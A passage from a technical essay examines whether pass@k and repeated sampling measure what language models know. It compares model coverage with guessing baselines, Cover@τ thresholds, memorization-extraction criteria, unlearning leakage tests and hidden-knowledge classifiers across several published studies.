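| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

They report that at k = 1,000 the mixture achieves about 93% of the coverage gains with 1% of the samples. That percentage seems to be the mixture's coverage divided by the model's, so it includes the 73% coverage that enumeration reaches alone. The mixture achieves 18 of the 24 points gained over enumeration for the 70B model and 14 of 21 for the 8B model. Ten samples therefore provide most of the benefit, but for the 8B model the next 990 add 7 points, or about nine problems, beyond what the mixture finds.

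To express coverage relative to guessing, Yona and colleagues define normalized coverage as

(model coverage − enumeration coverage) / (1 − enumeration coverage).

A value of 1 means the model covers every question, 0 means it does no better than enumeration, and a negative value means it does worse. For Llama-3-70B at k = 1,000, the value is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.89.

On EntityQuestions, enumeration overtook sampling from all four models at large k, and the mixture beat both. The better method varied by relation. For Gemini Flash, enumeration did better on the position a sportsperson plays and the country where a work was created, while sampling did better on spouses and children. The training split has only 52 different answers for playing position, but 9,608 for the name of someone's child.

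### Pythia-160M: from 0.27% to 57%

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew the MATH samples for *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), taking up to 10,000 per problem. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of the 128 problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. This large rise might suggest that even a tiny model has a hidden ability to do mathematics.

This is much less impressive when compared with enumeration. A list of 1,000 answers covers 73% of the same problems, more than Pythia-160M covers in 10,000 attempts. Extending the list to 10,000 answers could not lower its coverage, so the model's normalized coverage at k = 10,000 is at most −0.59. All eight Pythia models, including one with 12 billion parameters, did worse than enumeration.

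Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions by the 12-billion-parameter model that ended in the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one of these, for a problem about two cyclists, the model arrived at 10 = 4x and wrongly concluded that x = 5. The correct answer to the problem is 5, which is also the fifth most common answer in the training split. They contrast this with a check of 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier problems, in which more than 90% of the reasoning was valid. Ten solutions is a very small sample, but the result supports the explanation that the weaker model was mostly guessing.

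Brown and colleagues tested the same Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, and none produced a correct program in 10,000 samples per problem. They suggest this is because the models saw less code in training. Another likely reason is that a working program, unlike the number 5, is very hard to produce by luck.

### Does normalized coverage measure knowledge?

If a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses on the rest, its coverage is K + (1 − K)G. Solving for K gives (coverage − G) / (1 − G), so normalized coverage with G as the baseline is exactly the share of facts the model knows. But this holds only if the model's guesses succeed as often as enumeration does, and they might not for several reasons.

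Unlike enumeration, sampling often repeats answers. A model might know the playing positions of 60% of the athletes in a test and repeat a single wrong answer for each of the others. Its coverage would be 60% at every k. Once enumeration reached 90%, the model's normalized coverage would be −3, although it would still know 60% of the facts. Scoring below enumeration on EntityQuestions could therefore reflect repeated wrong answers as well as missing knowledge. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that k samples typically contain far fewer than k distinct answers. A fairer comparison would limit enumeration to the number of distinct answers the model produced, or would draw guesses at random from the list in proportion to their frequency.

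Enumeration also uses information that the model lacks. Its list comes from the same dataset as the test questions and ranks the answers to each relation, while the model sees only five examples. But enumeration does not use clues in the question. A guesser who noticed that Astrid Lindgren's name sounds Swedish would try Sweden long before reaching it on a list of common countries. The baseline can therefore be too high for some questions and too low for others.

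Grading may also favour enumeration. For EntityQuestions, Yona and colleagues accepted any answer with a word-overlap score (F1) above 0.5. They found this reliable on inspection, but it would accept "University of Cambridge" for "University of Oxford". A list of 1,000 different answers has many more chances of such a false match than 1,000 samples that repeat a few dozen answers.

The 128 questions are spread over 24 relations, so each relation contributes only about five. Normalized coverage is also unstable when guessing is easy. If enumeration covers 97% of the 128 questions, one more question answered correctly by the model raises its normalized coverage by 0.26, and if enumeration covers all of them, the formula divides by zero.

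Open-ended questions have no ready-made list of plausible answers. Yona and colleagues expect guessing to matter for these questions too, and give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, the giraffe, is not common in the training data, but anyone who kept naming land mammals would reach it. For a dataset such as SimpleQA, which has no fixed relations, a researcher would have to decide which answers are plausible for each question separately.

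No direct reply to *Keep Guessing?* seems to have appeared, but later work takes the problem into account. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons because random guessing inflates the scores. It keeps mathematics problems, with k up to 128, which works better for the AIME competition than for MATH-500. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the correct one only 12% of the time if all were equally likely. MATH-500 is a selection from the MATH dataset, on which enumeration did so well.

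### Choosing questions that are hard to guess

The simplest defence against guessing is to avoid questions that a guesser could answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues classify a relation as easy to guess if it has fairly few possible answers and the same answer can apply to many subjects. They contrast about 200 possible capitals with billions of possible spouses. (The real number of capitals is higher, because EntityQuestions also asks for the capitals of places such as Toledo District.) They classify seven of the 24 relations as easy to guess: occupation, music genre, playing position, language, capital, and the two about countries.

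They also required each relation to have a single, specific answer, which excluded questions such as "Where is [X] located?" Only five relations met both conditions. They dropped one of these, the name of someone's child, because answering it often depends on knowing the spouse. That left spouse, author, record label and manufacturer.

Manufacturer looks like the weakest of these choices. A few companies make a large share of well-known products, and a product's name often includes the company's. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the gold answer, but a question about the Volvo B58 remained because its gold answer is "Volvo Buses". Results on SliCK's test questions also suggest that manufacturers are easier to guess. Among facts that greedy decoding never got right, sampling produced a correct answer for 45% of manufacturers, 36% of record labels, 29% of spouses and 24%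 of authors. The manufacturer figure is close to the 47% for the easily guessed relations in the training split.

Restricting a test to relations that are hard to guess also changes what the results describe. In SliCK's training split, greedy decoding was correct under all ten prompts for 71% of the questions about where a work was created, but for only 3% of those about record labels. Some of that 71% is probably guessing, but some must be knowledge, and the restricted test leaves out both.

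A more modest step is to exclude yes/no questions because a model can guess the answer, as Cheng and colleagues do in FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 closed-book questions. They also kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered wrongly. If the models had guessed independently, this second filter would have kept only 3% of yes/no questions, compared with 84% of questions with 30 equally likely answers. These filters are adequate for FACTS Parametric, which scores single responses, since a random guess among 30 answers is right only 3% of the time. With 100 samples, however, the chance of at least one correct guess on the same question is 97%, so a benchmark designed for single answers may be unsuitable for pass@k.

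### A control using the model's own guesses

A more direct way to estimate guessing is to grade the samples from one question against the answer to another. If a model often outputs "journalist" when asked about people who are not journalists, the same answer about Scott McGrew is weak evidence that the model knows his occupation. This is a suggested control that no published test of pass@k on facts seems to use.

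It needs no new samples if the researcher has already drawn n for every question:

1. For each question, choose a set of other questions from the same relation that have different gold answers and that the model never answered correctly. Samples from a question that the model knows would mostly repeat one answer and understate how widely it guesses.
2. Grade the n samples from each of those questions against the gold answer to the original question.
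3. Put each resulting count into the unbiased estimator of pass@k and average the estimates. This gives the guessing baseline for that question.
4. Average the baselines over all questions to get G, and use it in place of enumeration in the formula for normalized coverage.

Unlike enumeration, this baseline repeats answers as often as the model does and needs no training split. It also reflects the temperature, the examples in the prompt and the grader's tendency to accept near misses. For the spouse relation, the baseline should be close to zero, which would confirm that spouses are hard to guess.

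The counts are also useful for individual facts. Suppose the model answers "journalist" in 5 of 160 samples for the average person in the comparison group. If that answer appears 3 times for McGrew, any-of-k scoring would count the fact as known, even though the model gives the answer less often for McGrew than for people with other jobs. If it appears 40 times, the model has probably connected the occupation with McGrew or with something in the question.

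*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) uses a similar control to study whether fine-tuned models reproduce copyrighted books. It scores the text generated for one book by its overlap with an unrelated book. The average score was 11.1, compared with 35.2 and 48.5 in the two main experiments, so chance could not explain the main results. Comparing two unrelated books directly, without any generated text, gave a score of only 0.9, so a chance level that ignored the model's output would have been far too low. Cao and colleagues' test with a hidden subject is similar, since it also measures which answers a model is most likely to give when it has no information about the subject.

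Cues in the subject's name remain a problem, because samples about people with English names do not show how the model would guess about someone with a Swedish name. A researcher could measure those guesses using invented names like those of Saynova and colleagues, by asking where several nonexistent people with Swedish names were born and counting how often the model answers "Sweden", Astrid Lindgren's country of birth. If the model gave that answer as often for them as for Lindgren, its correct answers about her would be no evidence that it knows where she was born, however high the hit rate.

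## Choosing k and a threshold

The any-of-k criterion has no explicit threshold, but the choice of k sets one. Pass@k exceeds one half when

p > 1 − 2^(−1/k) ≈ 0.69/k,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 10 samples, a fact is more likely to pass than to fail once its hit rate is above about 7%. With 100 samples the bar is 0.7%, and with 1,000 it is 0.07%. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 may look like a more thorough search for the same thing, but it also lowers the standard a hundredfold.

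Pass@k also lacks a sharp cutoff in the hit rate p. At any large k, the chance of passing climbs from 10% to 90% as p rises from about 0.1/k to 2.3/k, a 22-fold range. At k = 100, a fact with a hit rate of 0.1% passes about one time in ten, and a fact with a hit rate of 2.3% passes nine times in ten. For facts in between, the result depends a good deal on which samples are drawn.

As k grows without limit, the bar falls to zero, and pass@k measures only whether the sampler can produce the answer at all.

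### Cover@τ

Because of this limit, Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ, the fraction of questions with a hit rate of at least τ. It equals 1 at τ = 0 and never rises as τ increases. Low values of τ above 0 show how many questions the model answers correctly at least occasionally, and high values show how many it answers reliably.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this curve. For one question, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and pass@k is 0 at p = 0. Integrating the derivative therefore gives

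1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral adds up a weight for every threshold that the question meets. Averaging over all the questions replaces "this question meets τ" with the fraction that do, which is Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights form a Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally, and the average is the mean hit rate. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero, and half of it always lies below 1 − 2^(−1/k), the threshold from the start of this section. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 5%, so pass@100 is almost the same whether a model gets a fact right 10% or 90% of the time.

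Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a hit rate of 0.5 on every question, while model B always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, A reaches 99.9% and B is still at 50%. Cover@τ is 100% for A up to τ = 0.5 and 0% beyond it, while for B it is 50% at every threshold above zero. A has the higher pass@k at every k above 1, but those scores don't show that only B answers any questions reliably. A model that is ahead at every τ, however, is also ahead at every k.

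A real example comes from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test questions for one probability task have only 30 different answers between them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reached 100% pass@k at 8,192 samples. Random guessing among the 30 answers would reach 97% by 100 samples, so a perfect score at 8,192 is no evidence of skill.

On a harder form of the task, the same model did much better than its further-trained versions both at large k and at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. On average across five OMEGA tasks, it answered 14.9% of the questions correctly in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. The best of the further-trained versions reached 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively.

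In practice, p has to be estimated by c/n, which causes problems at low thresholds. With 100 samples and τ = 0.01, one correct answer is enough to pass, so the test is the same as any-of-100. A low threshold differs meaningfully from accepting any correct answer only when n is many times 1/τ. The table compares two rules with cutoffs near 1%.

| Hit rate p | Passes with at least 1 hit in 100 | Passes with at least 10 hits in 1,000 |
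|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 0.005 | 39% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.02 | 87% | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | ~100% |

Extra samples therefore help a threshold test as long as the required number of hits rises with the number of samples. Cover@τ does not specify what τ should be, and to choose it, researchers need some idea of what a low hit rate means.

### The dispute over a "capability boundary"

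Reasoning researchers have argued about this since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k at large k to measure what a model is capable of. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards sampled solutions that an automatic check accepts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct solutions more frequent but adds no new ones and loses some.

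Taking large-k results as the boundary of a model's ability means treating a rare success as a real ability. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls a problem "boundary" if p is below 10% but pass@256 is above 40%, and "out of reach" if pass@256 is 40% or less. The line between the two is at a p of about 0.2%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also takes large-k results as the boundary, and argues that training can move it if the problems come in a suitable order.

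Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that much of the evidence for crossovers, in which a lead at small k becomes a deficit at large k, was weaker than it looked. Of nine published models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. The length limit alone could create or hide a crossover, because truncated answers count as wrong. With a much higher limit, two small models did show one. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which training had made the model repeat one wrong answer. Yang notes that a problem with a per-attempt success rate of p = 0.01 has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, while one with p = 0.0001 has a 2.5% chance. A boundary at k = 256 therefore separates two success rates at which a single attempt would almost always fail.

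Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning because a large k makes lucky correct answers more likely. Among the grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On a harder competition, the figure was five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Pythia-12B did much worse, with faulty reasoning behind nine of ten correct answers. A stricter variant of pass@k, CoT-Pass@k, counts a sample only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

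A direct factual answer, such as "Journalist" when a model is asked for Scott McGrew's occupation, includes no reasoning to check. Asking the model to reason first would help less than it does in mathematics, because McGrew's occupation can't be derived from premises, and reasoning that ends in a guess can look just like reasoning that ends in a recalled answer. It is better to ask about the same fact in other ways, since a model that guessed correctly once will usually get the other versions wrong.

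### "Encoded" and "known" facts

Calderon and colleagues build this kind of cross-check into WikiProfile, which counts a fact as known only if most of the model's eight answers to each of four questions are correct. They also have a far more lenient category, counting a fact as "encoded" if the model passes the majority test on either of two tasks that include the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words.

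One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the model is given the article up to the word "bassist" and has to either continue the text or answer a question that follows it. In the knowledge test, the model has to name the bassist without the passage, and then name the band when given the bassist, with each question worded two ways.

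The gap between the categories was large in all but the weakest of the 13 models. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but Calderon and colleagues report that models of this class failed to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they could reason first. The table shows results without reasoning for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Encoded | Known | Encoded but not known |
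|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 13.5 |

The last two columns don't add up exactly to the first, partly because a few facts were known without being encoded. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 were the newest models in the comparison, and their successors may well recall more.

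Some of the gap follows from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" after one success out of two, but as "known" only after four out of four. If a model has a hit rate of 0.6 on each of the four questions, it passes a given question 59% of the time but all four only 12% of the time, assuming independent draws. It needs a hit rate of about 0.72 on every question for an even chance of passing all four. The passage may also help the model infer the answer, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts they judged hard to guess from it.

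The definitions don't explain all of it, however. On the two direct questions alone, which ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74% on the reverse questions. So it failed to recall about a sixth of the encoded facts even when it only had to name the bassist.

Calderon and colleagues tried five other thresholds, up to 0.99. The percentages changed, but the strongest models still had nearly all the facts encoded, and failures of recall made up an even larger share of the errors. To check whether eight samples per question were enough, they repeatedly resampled the answers and recalculated the share of facts that passed. The 90% interval was less than one percentage point wide. Eight samples therefore seem enough to estimate the totals, but errors in opposite directions cancel in a total, and the verdict on a single question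 with p = 0.6 is still close to a coin toss.

Eight samples are also too few to detect rare hits reliably. By Zhou's calculation, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 34% of the time if p is 0.05, and 8% of the time if p is 0.01. WikiProfile puts all the facts that GPT-5 failed to recall in the same category, though some probably have a hit rate of 0.4 and others a rate near zero.

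When the questions came with four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models and were easier for nine, which suggests that many of the unrecalled facts are present in some form. But the right answer only has to be more probable than three others, so a model might pick "Love and Money" from the list even if it writes that answer just 1% of the time when given no options.

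### When is a rare hit knowledge?

A hit rate p of 1% can mean that a model has learned the fact weakly, learned nothing about it, or learned something false. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare p with two other rates. The first is the guessing baseline, which is how often a model without the fact would give the correct answer. The second is how often the model gives its strongest wrong answer, meaning its most frequent incorrect one. The table shows four invented questions, all with p = 1%.

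| Question | Guessing baseline | Strongest wrong answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 99% | The model has learned the opposite, or nearly always says "yes" |
| Country | 12% | 40% | Guessing, or a mistaken belief |
| Spouse | 0.0001% | 60% | Some link to the right name, but a much stronger one to a wrong name |
| Spouse | 0.0001% | 0.1% | A weak link to the right name, with no serious rival |

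The two spouses are the strongest case for a lenient threshold. A model choosing at random among a million names would produce the right one once in a million samples on average. If a model produces it once in a hundred, that is 10,000 times the chance rate. The question doesn't contain the name, so the parameters must hold some information that connects the two people. A majority test would group this fact with marriages that never appeared in the training data.

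However, evaluators have to count lucky hits over the whole test. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being right by luck, they should expect about one lucky hit from 1,000 samples on each of 1,000 questions. If 50 questions have a single hit each, luck explains about one of them.

The objection to leniency is that a model can beat the baseline by a huge factor without knowing the fact. Suppose a model has learned that a certain film director married an actress from the same studio, but not which one, and it picks at random among 100 actresses who fit. Its hit rate is 1%, again 10,000 times the baseline. It has about 13 of the 20 bits needed to single out one name in a million. That is real information about the marriage, but each of the other 99 actresses turns up in the samples just as often as the wife.

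Comparing p with the probability of the most likely wrong answer exposes this case, because the right name is tied with 99 others. In the last row of the table, the right name is ten times as frequent as any rival, as we would expect if the model had a faint memory of the marriage itself. Seeing the difference takes many samples. In 1,000 draws, the right name would appear about ten times and its nearest rival about once. The Volvo B58 fails the same comparison, because the model strongly prefers "BMW".

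Giving the correct answer more often than any other is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model's most frequent answer is usually wrong if it comes up rarely. Someone who asks the model once and acts on the reply needs p, the probability that a single sample is correct, to be high, not just higher than the probability of each of 99 unlikely alternatives.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The weaker claim is that the model's parameters contain information about the fact. A hit rate clearly above the baseline is enough to support it, and sampling with a large k is a reasonable way to look for one. The stronger claim is that the model knows the fact. This should require the right answer to appear at least more often than any single wrong answer, and preferably in a majority of samples, which can usually be checked with far fewer samples. Any-of-k results are misleading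 mainly when evidence for the weaker claim is presented as evidence for the stronger one.

### How research on memorized text sets the threshold

Research on memorized text has faced the same problem, because copyright and privacy disputes can depend on whether a model stores a passage or produced it by chance. The usual test prompts the model with 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly.

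Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with a definition that states two numbers, the number of tries n and the required probability q. A passage is extractable if the chance of producing it at least once in n tries is at least q. If one try succeeds with probability p, this requires

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

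In one example, greedy decoding missed a passage because a single token in it ranked second in probability, but Pythia 12B still had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage on each sampled try. By the formula, 14 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. Choosing the number of tries, n, and the required chance of at least one success, q, sets a threshold on the per-try probability, p, just as requiring "pass@k above one half" does for a given k. Stating q is an improvement because "extractable in 1,000 tries" could otherwise mean a 10% chance of success or near certainty.

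For Pythia 2.8B and 10,000 emails from its training data, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while 9.04% counted as extractable under the most lenient settings. To check whether the extra passages were luck, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from a different collection, which the model had not seen. Even with q as low as 0.1, the rate for these emails was effectively zero up to 50,000 tries. They recommend no particular n or q, because one leaked phone number matters more than a stock phrase.

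Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, chose a threshold of p = 0.1% for a 50-token passage. This is demanding for a long text, though it would be very low for a yes/no question. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage would be only 0.5%. They add that a court may want a higher threshold than a scientist, because a passage that takes thousands of attempts to extract may do little practical harm.

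*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument and derives the threshold from data. The researcher scores passages from the training data and comparable passages that the model cannot have seen, and counts a passage as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all of the unseen ones. The fraction of unseen passages allowed above the threshold is the false-positive rate, which the researcher chooses beforehand.

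Longer continuations separated training passages from unseen ones more clearly. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia articles by 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages from articles written after its training ended. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. For books, the probability threshold could be very low. After the researchers removed quotations from older works, Llama 3.1 70B gave no unseen passage in the comparison books a probability above a limit of 10^−27 to 10^−21, depending on the book.

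If a model has a 10^−21 chance of generating a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat "memorized" and "extractable" as separate claims. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. They reject the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually produce any text, because they look at how many attempts a passage takes compared with similar text that the model never saw.

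Factual answers are often shorter than 10 tokens, so chance matches should be at least as serious a problem for them, except where the answer is as hard to predict as a stranger's name. A researcher could apply the same remedy to spouses by collecting 999 people who were already well known when the model's training ended but married afterwards, and computing the probability that the model assigns to each correct spouse. The researcher would have to leave out couples whose relationship was already public, since the model could have read about them. The tenth-highest probability would be the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. This measured baseline would replace the invented one of one in a million, and would also reflect partial clues such as nationality and profession.

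### Repeated sampling after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular information, such as someone's private details. A lenient test makes sense here because even one disclosure may be too many. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer scores either 0 or 1, this equals pass@k. They drew 200 samples per question and used the unbiased estimator for k up to 128. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses the same measure, with k = 64 at T = 1.

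In TOFU, one of their tests, the researchers train a model on facts about invented authors and then question it about them. Unlike tests of ordinary facts, TOFU also provides a model that was trained in the same way but never saw the facts in question. The table gives leakage at T = 1 for that model and four others.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
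| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The model in the second row could not have known the facts, yet it "leaked" 62.2% of them within 128 samples, through guesses, clues in the questions and perhaps grading errors. This complicates Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that most unlearning methods give only an illusion of forgetting. With the second row as the baseline, normalized coverage at k = 128 is 0.70 for the model trained on the facts and 0.33 for NPO, so NPO does seem to leave a good deal of the knowledge in place. For BLUR-NPO it is negative. Its leakage rises steeply with k, but no more than we would expect from a model that never knew the facts.

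A second test, based on news articles, produced a clear example of a lucky hit. The question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The model that had never been trained on the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 samples. Since the question includes the number 666, a nearby number is an easy guess.

RULE-GradDiff, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, raises the opposite problem. Its leakage is 4.1%, far below the 62.2% of a model that never learned the facts. That is good if the only aim is to keep the answers from appearing, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. A model that had forgotten the facts would sometimes guess right, so one that almost never does may have learned which answers to avoid, just as a 1% hit rate on a yes/no question can be a sign that the model has learned something. It may also just give vaguer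 answers. Comparing how often it produces the correct answer with how often it produces equally plausible wrong ones would help distinguish these explanations.

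## What a thousand samples per question showed

To test whether any-of-k measures knowledge, researchers need another way to tell what a model knows that does not depend on what it writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for every question and trained a classifier to judge proposed answers from a model's internal states. The classifier often failed to pick out correct answers that the model had produced, and it sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model had never produced one.

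### The experiment

Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 1,700 test questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The gold answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

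As a model processes a question followed by an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. For comparison, Gekhman and colleagues also scored every candidate in three ways that use only the model's outputs: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), for which they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

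They trained the classifier on one correct and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. If the correct answers had come from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it did not know, the classifier might have learned to recognize familiar questions, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

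### Correct answers that the models could not pick out

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under different ways of choosing one answer. In the second-to-last row, a question counts as correct if any of its 1,000 samples is correct.

| Answer chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
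| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest classifier score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Any correct sample | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Highest classifier score, missing gold answers added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest classifier score works better than the other practical methods, but it picks a correct answer for only about half of the questions that have one among their samples. For the other half, which make up 20.6% of all questions, the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong answer. That is nearly as many questions as greedy decoding gets right.

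Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed these answers rather than known them. Gemma's results give this some support. It has the lowest average hit rate of the three models (11.3%) but the highest coverage (49.8%), so its correct samples are spread over more questions, with fewer on each, as we would expect from a model that guesses widely. The prompts may have added to the difference. Llama and Mistral were told they could reply "None" if they could not answer, but Gemma was not, and a "None" reply cannot be a lucky guess.

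Some of the hits are probably grading errors. The audit of the grader implies that it wrongly accepted about 130 answers to the roughly 1,270 spouse questions across the three models. If each error fell on a different question, about a tenth of the spouse questions would have a false hit, although many of those would also have a genuine one. The error rate was higher for manufacturers and lower for record labels. Grading errors could account for a few points of the 44.3%, but hardly for all of the 20.6%.

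Other hits may come from answers that the model nearly chose. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities behind wrong answers to trivia questions. In 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that could begin the correct answer. This overstates the number of near misses, because most of those wrong answers began with a correct first token and then continued incorrectly, as "Adam Levine" does when the answer is "Adam Smith". In the rest, 9% of all errors, the model gave substantial probability to a correct first token but chose a different one. The correct answer could then turn up dozens of times in 1,000 samples, so it would be odd to call it a guess.

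The classifier may also be at fault. Gekhman and colleagues did not look for the best one, since a single example was enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. The problem would be more basic if true and false beliefs looked alike inside the model, because no classifier of this kind could then reliably choose the right answer over a well-established wrong one, even if the model had learned both. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that they do look alike when a model retrieves incorrect knowledge, according to the summary in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026).

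Counting how often the correct answer appears would help separate these explanations. A correct answer that appears 200 times in 1,000 samples is a serious candidate, whereas one that appears once could be a guess or a grading error. The published accuracy table does not distinguish these cases. The samples would also be enough for the guessing control suggested earlier, in which a researcher grades the answers to one spouse question against the gold answer to another.

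Methods other than this classifier also have difficulty choosing the correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) made Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer with each of 36 characters in turn. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the resulting answers was correct. Some of these must have been guesses, since an opening letter is a strong hint. But when the researchers used the model's own scores to choose among the answers, accuracy rose only slightly, because the answer the model would have given without a required first character usually scored higher.

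### Correct answers that never appeared

The Volvo B58 question gives an idea of how a model could recognize an answer that it almost never writes. These are the scores of Gemma's candidates:

| Candidate | Grade | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
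| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the eight pairs by probability, in five by P(True) and in all eight by the classifier. P(True) also gives a very high score to "Volvo Buses", which the model practically never generates, but it scores "BMW Group" equally high.

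Gekhman and colleagues present this as a case where the model knows the answer but fails to express it. The example is less decisive than the perfect ranking suggests. "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" by only 0.015, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off would reject all six candidates. A random ordering would put the two correct answers on top one time in 15. A classifier that gave higher scores to answers repeating a word from the question would also rank them first, because the question contains the word "Volvo".

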